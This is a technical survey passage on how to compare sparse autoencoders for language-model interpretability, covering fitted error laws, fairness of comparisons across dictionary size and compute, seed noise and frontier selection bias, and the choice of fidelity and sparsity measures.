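
### A fitted law for the error

Instead of joining points, one can assume a formula and estimate its constants. Gao and colleagues did this for TopK SAEs on GPT-4, varying the dictionary size n and the number of active latents k. They trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped falling, then fitted:

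FVU(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active because of the product ln k ln n. It is proportional to n to the power −0.16 at k = 32 and to the power −0.22 at k = 128. The second term does not involve n, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. Gao and colleagues had not expected this remaining error, but including a term for it made their fits much better. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise that no dictionary captures efficiently.

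Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Dictionary size | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Each row gives a sparsity–fidelity curve, including at values of k for which nobody trained an SAE. The curves have no inward bends because, for a fixed n, the formula is a sum of two decreasing powers of k. If the formula is right, a penalty on L0 could in principle reach every point on the curves.

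The third row is an extrapolated prediction of what an SAE with 16 million latents would achieve if trained to convergence. Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train theirs that far, so they left it out of the fit. The last row extrapolates much further, to an infinite dictionary. It can't be literally true, since such a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it describes the limit this training method seemed to be approaching at the sizes tested.

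Gao and colleagues restrict the formula to small k because it doesn't bring the error to zero as k approaches the number of neurons. The constants also don't transfer to other models. With k held fixed, larger language models required larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### What makes a comparison unfair

The fitted law shows how much dictionary size can distort a comparison. An SAE with 131,072 latents has an FVU of 0.34 at k = 128. According to the formula, a dictionary of about 440,000 latents reaches the same error at k = 64. If two methods were equally good, the one with a dictionary 3.4 times as large could therefore reach the same fidelity with half as many active latents. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is "not a fair comparison". Lieberum and colleagues also found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at a given L0.

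Comparing methods at the same dictionary size is still unfair if one method gets more training. In *Gemma Scope*, SAEs with about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million on 16 billion, and the sizes in between on 8 billion. The difference between the narrowest and widest SAEs therefore combines the effects of size and data. Training them all on the same number of tokens would have left the larger ones further from convergence, because larger dictionaries take longer to converge. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so a dictionary eight times as large needed almost four times as many tokens. Researchers can train every SAE to convergence or give each the same computing budget, and the two rules may favour different methods.

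Tuning is harder to equalise, because using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every method favours whichever method suits that rate. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five penalties for the ReLU SAEs, and three learning rates and five penalties for the Gated SAEs. This protects the older methods from losing because of one bad setting.

#### Matching L0 in name only

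Results from October 2026 show how far achieved L0 can be from its target. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) propose SAEs that use class labels during training, so that each latent comes with the classes it belongs to. They trained several types of SAE on ImageNet photos, using activations from CLIP, a model that links images and text. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents and a target L0 of about 380. The table below gives averages over five random seeds, with explained variance converted to FVU.

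| Method | Achieved L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 380 | 0.030 |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 0.027 |
| Matryoshka | 381 | 0.032 |
| JumpReLU | 383 | 0.014 |
| ReLU | 346 | 0.101 |
| Top-AFA | 1,184 | 0.009 |
| ClasSAE | 380 | 0.066 |
| ClasSAE with a penalty on strengths | 444 | 0.136 |

The methods that control L0 directly are within 1% of the target. The ReLU SAE and the penalised ClasSAE miss it by 9% and 17%, because Stępień and colleagues could only adjust their L0 indirectly, through a penalty. Top-AFA chooses the number of active latents for each input. Fixing that number at 380 would have removed its distinguishing feature, so they excluded it from the comparison.

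These mismatches almost certainly don't change the ranking of the ReLU SAE. Even if its error fell in full proportion as L0 rose from 346 to 380, which is a generous assumption, its FVU would be about 0.09, still three times that of TopK. The penalised ClasSAE needs no such adjustment, because it uses more latents than all the others except Top-AFA and still has the largest error. Top-AFA has the lowest error but uses three times as many latents as JumpReLU, so neither dominates the other. A fair comparison would require JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 near 1,184.

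Compute was equal in one sense and unequal in another. Every method made 50 passes over the data with the same learning rate, but the ClasSAE variants took about an hour each and the others under ten minutes. Since ClasSAE reconstructed worse than most of its rivals, the extra time does not explain the result. (Its purpose was to align latents with classes, and the paper acknowledges the cost in reconstruction.)

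The larger limitation is that all these SAEs have the same high target L0. CLIP's activations here have 768 entries, so 380 active latents is about half that number. The table doesn't show whether JumpReLU would keep its lead at an L0 of 50, where a person might hope to read the active latents one by one.

#### A claim to have gone beyond the frontier

AdaptiveK SAEs activate more latents on more complex text. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages, then trained a probe to predict the ratings from the activations of the language model under study. The SAE uses the probe's prediction to set the number of active latents. They report that, in tests on eight language models, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other types of SAE at the same L0. They conclude that AdaptiveK "transcends" the traditional frontier, "achieving results unreachable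 by other SAEs".

An SAE that dominates the old ones becomes part of the frontier, so strictly nothing can be beyond it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some rivals matched or beat AdaptiveK's fidelity with more than ten times as many active latents. They dismiss these cases as violating the trade-off, but when a rival has both higher fidelity and a higher L0, neither it nor AdaptiveK dominates the other. This leaves the claim that AdaptiveK improves the frontier over some range of L0.

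AdaptiveK has the same trade-off as other methods. When Yao and colleagues raised the maximum number of active latents from 320 to 480 and then 640, the average number rose from 214 to 313 and then 415, and FVU fell from 0.257 to 0.232 and then 0.211. The average is also hard to predict from the settings. With the range fixed at 20 to 320, changing how steeply the number of latents rises with complexity moved the average from 188 to 232.

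The curves are weaker evidence of an improvement than they appear, mainly because the training was so short. Yao and colleagues trained all the SAEs on the same 250,000 activations, one from the last token of each passage. With batches of 2,048, AdaptiveK had about 122 training steps, whereas the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues had almost 2 million. Using the same data makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it may mainly measure which method learns fastest early in training. AdaptiveK also had the benefit of the complexity ratings, and JumpReLU was not among the seven methods it was compared with.

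Another reason for doubt is that two of the paper's tables give different explained variances, 0.743 and 0.80, for what appears to be the same AdaptiveK configuration on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 214 active latents. The paper does not explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from nearly doubling the number of active latents.

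## How large must a gap between two frontiers be to count?

In the invented example with six SAEs, method B had a hypervolume of 40.1 and method A had 39.0. If both teams retrained their SAEs with new random seeds, every FVU would shift a little, and so would the two areas. A shift in one SAE's FVU changes its method's area by that shift times the width of the SAE's strip. If L0 stays fixed and the FVUs vary independently with standard deviation s, the difference between the areas has a standard deviation of about 156s. B's lead of 1.1 is two standard deviations when s is 0.0035. The lead would be clear if s were 0.001 and well within the noise if s were 0.01.

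### Where the variation comes from

Random variation enters a comparison at four points:

1. The evaluation sample: another 2,048 passages would give a slightly different L0 and FVU.
2. The evaluation seed: some scores involve random choices even on a fixed text, such as which latents to inspect. Computing FVU on a fixed text involves none.
3. The training seed: this sets the SAE's starting weights and usually the order of the training data.
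4. The stopping point: scores keep moving during training, so a run that ended slightly earlier or later would score differently.

Evaluating one trained SAE repeatedly, on new passages and with new seeds, reveals only the first two sources of variation. A very precise score for one SAE can therefore be weak evidence about its method. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also counts the search for good settings, such as the learning rate, as a source of variation, so a full repetition would include that search.

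Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and measured them at nine points during training. The variant accounted for 39% of the variance in reconstruction error, the stopping point for 61% (partly because the error fell as training went on) and the seed for almost none. The variants ranked in the same order under all three seeds. The seed mattered far more in a test of removing an unwanted association by switching off 20 latents, where it accounted for 68% of the variance and the variant for 15%. Three seeds give only rough estimates of these shares, but the results suggest that using one run per setting is less risky for a sparsity–fidelity curve than for a curve with some other score on the vertical axis.

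Two SAEs can have similar errors but different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs differing only in their random seed share fewer latents when the dictionary is larger or more latents are active, and share more when they are trained longer.

Chanin also gives a threshold for comparing two SAEs evaluated once each. Their scores should differ by at least 3.93s, where s is the standard deviation over five evaluations of one SAE. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2, and the remaining factor of 2.78 allows for s being only a rough estimate from five evaluations. By the same formula, averaging three evaluations per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5s. (Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too low for this formula.) Passing the threshold shows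 that two particular SAEs differ, but comparing their methods requires an s calculated from separately trained SAEs.

### Why frontiers favour lucky runs

A lucky result is harder to dominate, so it is more likely to stay on the frontier. Suppose ten SAEs trained with the same method have the same L0 and the same true FVU, and each measured FVU includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. On average, the lowest of the ten measurements is 1.54s below the true value, while the lowest of three would be only 0.85s below it. So if two methods are equally good, but one is used to train ten SAEs and the other three, the first appears better by about 0.7s on average.

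The same effect occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the predicted profit. It also cites work on model selection in which this kind of overfitting was as large as the differences between algorithms.

In a real sweep the runs are not equally good, so part of the best run's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard formula for that part. If the true values have variance σ² and the noise has variance e², the genuine share of the lead over the average is σ²/(σ² + e²). When the two variances are equal, the best of ten runs leads the average by about 2.2e, and half of that lead is due to noise.

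The bias is largest when researchers train many SAEs near the same L0 and plot the best, and negligible when the runs in a sweep are so widely spaced that they hardly compete with each other. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues tried one more learning rate for ReLU SAEs than for Gated SAEs. If all the learning rates had been equally good, the extra one would have given the ReLU SAEs an advantage of only about 0.2s by chance.

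*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) plots the best seed for each configuration on synthetic data and also reports the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds. The seed could substantially affect how well the SAEs learned concepts, but the overall trends stayed the same.

How to correct for luck depends on where it came from. If an SAE did well because the evaluation passages happened to suit it, testing it on new passages removes the advantage. If it was lucky in training, the advantage remains on new passages and benefits anyone who downloads that SAE, but someone who trains a new one by the same method should not expect it.

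Hu and Tang measured how much luck inflates scores in a different setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The bias should be much smaller for FVU, which is usually averaged over millions of tokens, than for scores based on a few hundred examples.

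### Optimistic and pessimistic frontiers

Some of the chosen results may turn out to dominate others when measured on fresh data. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that one can't simply drop the dominated ones, because a user might already have picked one of them based on the first measurements. Dropping them would also reward a method for returning as many results as possible and relying on the test data to select among them.

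One proposal is to choose the frontier on validation data and then compute two frontiers from the chosen results on test data. The optimistic frontier keeps the results that no other chosen result dominates. The pessimistic frontier keeps those that do not dominate any other chosen result, so it shows how badly a user's choice could turn out.

Suppose the three SAEs on the validation frontier have (L0, FVU) values of (20, 0.30), (40, 0.22) and (80, 0.20). On the test text, the FVU of the SAE at L0 80 rises to 0.23 and the other values stay the same, so the SAE at L0 40 now dominates it. The optimistic frontier drops the SAE at L0 80, and the pessimistic frontier drops the SAE at L0 40. With the reference point at (100, 0.40), the optimistic frontier has a hypervolume of 12.8 and the pessimistic frontier has one of 9.4.

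Feurer and colleagues tried this on a dataset of German loan applicants. They tuned a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) by trying random settings. The two axes were precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). The table gives the hypervolumes.

| Model and frontier | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials | 500 trials |
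|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, validation | 0.5660 | 0.6357 | 0.6426 | 0.6563 |
| Forest, optimistic | 0.5833 | 0.6128 | 0.6272 | 0.6382 |
| Forest, pessimistic | 0.5651 | 0.5972 | 0.6060 | 0.5721 |
| Linear, validation | 0.5804 | 0.5943 | 0.6330 | 0.6340 |
| Linear, optimistic | 0.5989 | 0.5798 | 0.5994 | 0.5918 |
| Linear, pessimistic | 0.5970 | 0.5628 | 0.5860 | 0.5641 |

Between 200 and 500 trials, the forest's validation hypervolume rose from 0.6426 to 0.6563 while its pessimistic hypervolume fell from 0.6060 to 0.5721. The longer search found better results, as the optimistic figure shows, but it also added more results to the validation frontier that did not hold up outside the validation data. Someone looking at just the validation figures would have seen only the improvement.

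Feurer and colleagues count one method as the winner if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model wins after 50 trials, the forest wins after 200, and neither wins after 500. They also report no winner after 100 trials, but by their own figures the forest wins, because its pessimistic hypervolume (0.5972) exceeds the linear model's optimistic one (0.5798). Even after 200 trials, the forest's frontier did not dominate all of the linear model's results.

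The gap between the two frontiers reflects only changes in how the chosen results compare with each other, so the frontiers are not confidence limits. The gap is zero if all the results get worse together, and always zero for a method that returns a single result. After 50 trials, the linear model's pessimistic hypervolume was 0.017 higher than its validation hypervolume, while the forest's was almost unchanged. That shift is larger than the 0.014 by which the linear model won, so a different split of the data could easily have changed which model won. Karl and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure over several splits and averaging the hypervolumes, since a single split can give a highly variable estimate.

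### What a sampled frontier can guarantee

Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, prove that a frontier computed from a sample covers the true one but may also include results far from it. Suppose every candidate model's sample value on each axis is within C of its true value. For any model on the true frontier, some model on the sampled frontier is at least as good in the sample on every axis. Its true values can be at most 2C worse, because each model's sample values can be off by C.

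The reverse does not hold, and their counterexample uses labels assigned by coin toss. Each classifier divides a line into segments, predicts one label per segment, and is judged on its number of breaks and its error rate. Every classifier has a true error rate of one half, so only those without breaks are on the true frontier. In a finite sample, however, each extra break lets a classifier fit the random labels a little better. The sampled frontier therefore includes classifiers with more and more breaks, and it shows a trade-off between breaks and error that does not exist.

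The counterexample depends on measuring error on the same data used for fitting, so evaluating SAEs on text they were not trained on makes the problem much milder. It can still arise where a curve is nearly flat. If two SAEs have an FVU of 0.100 at an L0 of 150 and 0.099 at 180, the second may be on the frontier only because of noise. For LASSO, a method of sparse regression, Súkeník and Lampert advise checking the solutions on validation data if sparsity matters. They also show that minimising a weighted sum of the objectives on the sample comes close to minimising the true sum, for all weights at once. False frontier points are therefore less of a problem for a user with fixed weights than for someone who interprets the shape of the curve.

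Another approach is to smooth the measurements before choosing the best settings. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) notes that noisy data don't reveal the true frontier even among the settings already tried, and suggests choosing by a fitted model's average predictions instead. The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs could be used this way, since it pools information from all of them, but a poor fit would make the choice unreliable.

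### Confidence regions

Another approach is to keep every result that could be on the frontier, given the uncertainty. Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, give each candidate a confidence interval on every axis. They discard a candidate only if another would dominate it even when the candidate is at the best end of its intervals and the other is at the worst end of its own. Consider SAEs at (40, 0.20) and (50, 0.21), with L0 known exactly. This rule keeps the second SAE if each FVU is uncertain by ±0.01, because its FVU could be 0.20 and the first one's 0.21, but discards it if the uncertainty is ±0.004.

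If all the intervals are correct together with 95% confidence, the remaining set contains every truly undominated candidate with at least 95% probability, though it may also contain dominated ones. The same intervals also give a confidence region for the frontier. Zhao and Eckman tested a related version, for finding the best design within a limit on waiting time, on a simulated queueing system with 1,001 designs. It kept the best design in all 1,000 repetitions while discarding about 95% of the others. A resampling procedure they had adapted to the task kept the best design in only 95 repetitions.

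The method needs several training runs per SAE to be useful. With six SAEs, each interval must have a confidence level of about 99.1% to give the six a joint confidence level of 95%. If the noise is normal and L0 is exact, five seeds per SAE give an interval of about 2.2s on either side of the mean, where s is the sample standard deviation across seeds. Three seeds give 6.2s, mainly because three values are too few to estimate s well.

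*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) studies a problem where caution trades off against regret, and draws a "certified" frontier from upper bounds on both. These bounds guarantee that whichever point a user picks, its expected values are no worse than those shown. This suits someone choosing one SAE to use, but a method with few runs will look worse simply because its bounds are wider.

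Economists have developed tests for a whole frontier, including settings that nobody has tried. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) tests whether a given decision algorithm lies on the frontier between accuracy and equal treatment of two groups. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) adds confidence sets that are valid in large samples, even when outcomes are known only for some people, such as borrowers who received a loan.

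Both papers rely on the set of achievable outcomes being convex, which holds because their algorithms may randomise. SAEs would have the same property if each token were sent at random to one of two SAEs. L0 and FVU would then fall on the straight line between the two SAEs' values, but a reader would have to understand two dictionaries, so these tests don't apply naturally to SAEs.

### A procedure for comparing two methods

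For SAEs, the following procedure deals with most of these problems at a manageable cost.

1. Before training, fix the range of L0, the reference point, the scale of the axes, the tuning budget and the smallest gap that would matter. In the work of Hu and Tang, a decline in accuracy that appeared in exploratory runs with three seeds did not recur in the pre-registered study.
2. Repeat each method's whole sweep with at least five training seeds, including any tuning, and give both methods the same number of runs.
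3. Choose settings on one text and measure both methods on another, using the same passages for both. Some passages are hard for every SAE, and pairing cancels that shared difficulty. If the two methods' errors on a passage have a correlation of 0.98, pairing makes the sampling error of their difference about seven times smaller.
4. Compute one hypervolume per seed. Pooling five seeds into one frontier would keep the luckiest run at each L0, which is worth about 1.16s when the runs are equally good.
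5. Subtract one method's hypervolume from the other's for each seed, and compute a confidence interval for the average difference.

A common way to get the interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed differences with replacement and records how much their average varies. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) draws 20,000 such samples from the hypervolume differences of five seeds. Five differences allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible samples, so the paper's later analyses use them all. Its intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons or for picking the strongest competitor.

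Resampling whole sweeps is important because resampling the individual SAEs on a frontier would leave some out and duplicate others. Duplicates add no area, so the hypervolume would be too low.

With only five seeds, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Suppose B's lead over A in five paired sweeps is −0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.6, which averages 1.1. The bootstrap interval of 0.26 to 1.96 excludes zero, but the t interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimated spread, is −0.28 to 2.48 and includes it. The t interval is the safer choice here, although it assumes the differences are roughly normal.

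The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids that assumption by using only the signs and ranks of the differences, but with five pairs its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625. *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014) applied this test to 25 runs per setting, which is feasible for small optimisation problems but rarely for SAEs.

The intended use has to determine the smallest gap that matters. In the invented example, A's FVU falls by about 0.03 for each doubling of L0 between 40 and 100, so lowering FVU by 0.004 is about as useful as cutting active latents by 10%. If a user would ignore anything smaller, the matching hypervolume margin is about 0.7. B is better by a worthwhile amount if the whole interval lies above 0.7, and the methods are practically equal if it lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The t interval above meets neither condition, so the comparison is undecided.

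If the average and spread stayed the same, seven seeds (42 SAEs) would be enough to show that B is ahead at all. Showing that its lead exceeds the margin would take about 33 seeds (nearly 200 SAEs).

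## Which quantities should go on the axes?

The comparisons so far have mostly measured simplicity by L0 and fidelity by FVU. Researchers also use several other measures of each, and the choice of measures can change which SAE ranks higher.

### Squared error and FVU

On a single layer, squared error and FVU rank SAEs in the same order, because they differ only by a constant factor. Both give more weight to directions in which the activations vary more, and in some models one direction outweighs all the others.

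The cause is a small number of activation entries that become enormous on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then:

FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions)

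SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 1 − w times the FVU in the remaining directions, where w is the dominant direction's share of the total variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Two SAEs on the same layer have the same factor 1 − w, so their ranking usually stays the same, but a large difference between them can look negligible. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B at the same k. By the formula above, this raises the total explained variance by only about 0.01 percentage points.

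Comparisons across layers or models are less reliable because w differs between them. Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes helps. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Reporting a second FVU, computed with the direction removed, works for both models.

### The rise in loss and loss recovered

A small squared error can still make the model's predictions much worse if it alters something the model relies on. To test this, researchers run the model with the reconstructions in place of the original activations and measure how much its prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lieberum and colleagues used this rise as their main measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one.

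Many papers convert the rise into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with reconstructions) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is usually the loss when zeros replace the activations. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose a model's original loss is 2.5 and the reconstructions raise it to 2.7. If the baseline loss is 10, the score is 7.3/7.5, or 0.973. If the baseline loss is 4.5, the score is 1.8/2, or 0.90, even though the reconstructions raise the loss by 0.2 in both cases.

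| Baseline loss | Score if the loss rises to 2.7 | Score if the loss rises to 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A high baseline also reduces the differences between scores. Halving the damage adds 0.05 to the score in the second row but only 0.013 in the first.

Putting zeros in the residual stream wipes out the running total that all later layers read. This causes a very high loss, so even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They prefer to report this equivalent training compute because it shows quality in absolute terms, though calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for similar models.

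Within one layer of one model, loss recovered is the rise in loss on a different scale, so both give the same frontier. Averaging over layers can make the two measures rank methods differently. Suppose two layers have baseline losses of 10 and 4.5, and the original loss is 2.5. Method A raises the loss by 0.20 on the first layer and 0.10 on the second, while method B raises it by 0.30 and 0.05. A has the smaller average rise (0.15 against 0.175), but B has the higher average loss recovered (0.968 against 0.962), because a given rise counts for less in the layer with the higher baseline. Anyone who reports loss recovered should therefore also give the baseline and original losses.

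### Divergence between output distributions

Prediction loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and with the reconstruction it gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the loss doesn't change, even though the probabilities of the other two tokens have swapped.

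The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and here it is about 0.04. If the text were sampled from the original model, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. On real text the two can differ, and a reconstruction can lower the loss by chance.

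Loss recovered can exceed 1. In *C²R* (2026), every type of SAE except Matryoshka had full recovery at every sparsity level, so the score could not distinguish those types. The paper also gives a score based on KL divergence, which does not have this problem. KL divergence is usually the better choice for comparing good SAEs.

### When fidelity measures disagree

If all these measures ranked SAEs alike, researchers could use whichever takes the least compute. Gao and colleagues found some agreement between them. Among TopK SAEs with the same L0 and different dictionary sizes, both KL divergence and the rise in loss followed a clean power law in squared error. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs disturbed GPT-2 Small's predictions less than the other types did, so a curve based on squared error understates their advantage.

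The measures disagree more when comparing different parts of a model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-4B, the attention SAEs explained a large share of the variance, while the MLP SAEs in the middle layers explained notably less. But the model kept more of its predictive performance with the MLP reconstructions than with the attention ones, so the choice of where to work would depend on the measure used.

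Lieberum and colleagues saw another mismatch in Gemma 2, where FVU was similar at all three places but the loss rose most with residual-stream SAEs. They suggest that one layer's output is only a small part of the residual stream, so even a relatively large error in it has little effect on the total. This could also explain why Qwen3-4B tolerated poor MLP reconstructions, but not why it was so sensitive to errors in attention outputs. Without testing the idea, He and colleagues suggest that attention carries relations between tokens that are harder to recover.

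The measures also responded differently to sparsity. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. A dominant direction like the one in Qwen-2.5-7B could produce this pattern in the residual stream, although neither paper measures it in Qwen3.

#### Decoder-preserving SAEs

SAEs with the same error and L0 can lose different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation, but each distorts predictions that depend on the entry it gets wrong.

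Deshpande therefore added a term to the training loss. It penalises differences between the predictions of a linear probe fitted to the original activations and one refitted to the reconstructions, averaged over many random targets. He trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Each pair had a decoder-preserving SAE, trained with this term, and an ordinary one with the same starting weights and data. The table shows the results for the decoder-preserving SAEs relative to their partners.

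| Measure | Change across the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Difference in probe predictions | 10.6% to 11.4% lower |
| Squared error | 0.06% to 0.31% lower |
| KL divergence on web text | 0.9% to 2.6% lower |
| Accuracy on name prediction | 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower |

The name-prediction prompts are sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 Small got 99.66% of the 2,048 prompts right with its original activations. All three decoder-preserving SAEs did worse than their partners on this task but better on every other measure in the table.

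One likely reason is that a refitted probe can adapt to a distorted reconstruction, whereas the later layers of GPT-2 cannot. Averages over ordinary text are also a poor measure of fidelity on a particular task, because sentences that involve the task are rare on the web. Three pairs on one layer of a small model are enough to show that better average fidelity does not guarantee better fidelity on a given task, but too few to show how often this happens elsewhere. Someone who plans to study one behaviour should measure fidelity on prompts that produce it, as well as KL divergence on ordinary text.

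### What L0 leaves out

L0 does not account for whether the dictionary has 16,000 entries or a million. It also gives equal weight to a latent active on every second token and one active once in a million tokens, although a reader learns much more about the text from seeing the rare one.

Merging concepts can improve L0. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens and both are present on 1%. An SAE with one latent for each concept has an L0 of 0.20. A second SAE has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". It reconstructs the activations equally well but has an L0 of 0.19, because one latent replaces two whenever both concepts are present. By L0, the second SAE is simpler, although few people would find the extra latent helpful.

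### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring simplicity in bits. Imagine two people who share an SAE's dictionary. To describe an activation, one of them sends the other a list of the active latents and their strengths. Picking out one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes B bits, so a description needs at most roughly:

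L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

Consider two invented SAEs with the same FVU:

| SAE | Dictionary size | L0 | Bits per token, B = 7 | Bits per token, B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16,384 | 40 | 840 | 1,200 |
| Wide | 1,048,576 | 33 | 891 | 1,188 |

The wide SAE has the lower L0, but each of its latents takes 20 bits to identify, compared with 14 for the narrow SAE. The narrow SAE has the shorter description when each strength takes 7 bits, but the wide SAE's description is 1% shorter when each strength takes 16.

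Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. They also consider an extreme dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. They get that figure by multiplying B by log₂ D, but the formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The GPT-2 SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance.

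A more exact count uses how often each latent is active. Stating whether a latent with frequency p is active takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. In the example with concepts A and B, two latents need 0.938 bits and three need 0.954, so the simpler dictionary is better by description length, though not by L0. If A and B occurred together on 8% of tokens instead of 1%, the three latents would need 0.685 bits, so a separate latent for the combination would shorten the description.

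Several assumptions go into these counts:

- The SAEs must have the same fidelity, because the formula has no term for error. Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerance and compare only SAEs that meet it, so the fidelity measure still matters.
- Someone has to choose B. They lower the precision until the error goes beyond the tolerance, and as the table shows, the result can decide the winner.
- A reader can understand each latent separately, so the cost of the whole is the sum of the parts. If some latents only make sense together, the count is too low.
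- The dictionary itself costs nothing, which is reasonable only with enough text. At 8 bits per entry, the wide dictionary would take about 6.4 billion bits for GPT-2. Spread over a billion tokens that adds 6 bits per token, but over a million tokens it adds more than 6,000.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) relaxes two of these assumptions by including separate terms for the remaining error and the dictionary. It uses the total description length to choose how many dimensions to give each group of latents that activate together, and finds that about three per group gives the shortest descriptions.

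Some direct evidence also suggests that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with equal error on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits and denser ones had latents that looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but it is based on inspecting samples of latents from one simple dataset.

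In language models, the correction for dictionary size is often small because log₂ D grows slowly. Under the law fitted to the GPT-4 SAEs, expanding a dictionary from 131,072 latents to 3.4 times that size reduces k from 128 to 64 at the same error. With B = 7, the description shortens from 3,072 bits to about 1,650, so both description length and L0 are lower for the larger dictionary.

### Compute and dictionary size as hidden axes

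The larger GPT-4 dictionary in that comparison would need about 2.2 times as many tokens to converge as the smaller one, at the rate Gao and colleagues measured. If compute per token is proportional to dictionary size, training it would take about seven times as much compute in total. A plot of L0 against FVU shows the gain in sparsity but not the extra compute.

The nominal dictionary size can be misleading too, since some latents never activate. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were in use. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents went unused without countermeasures. Such latents add parameters and computation but have no activations to interpret.

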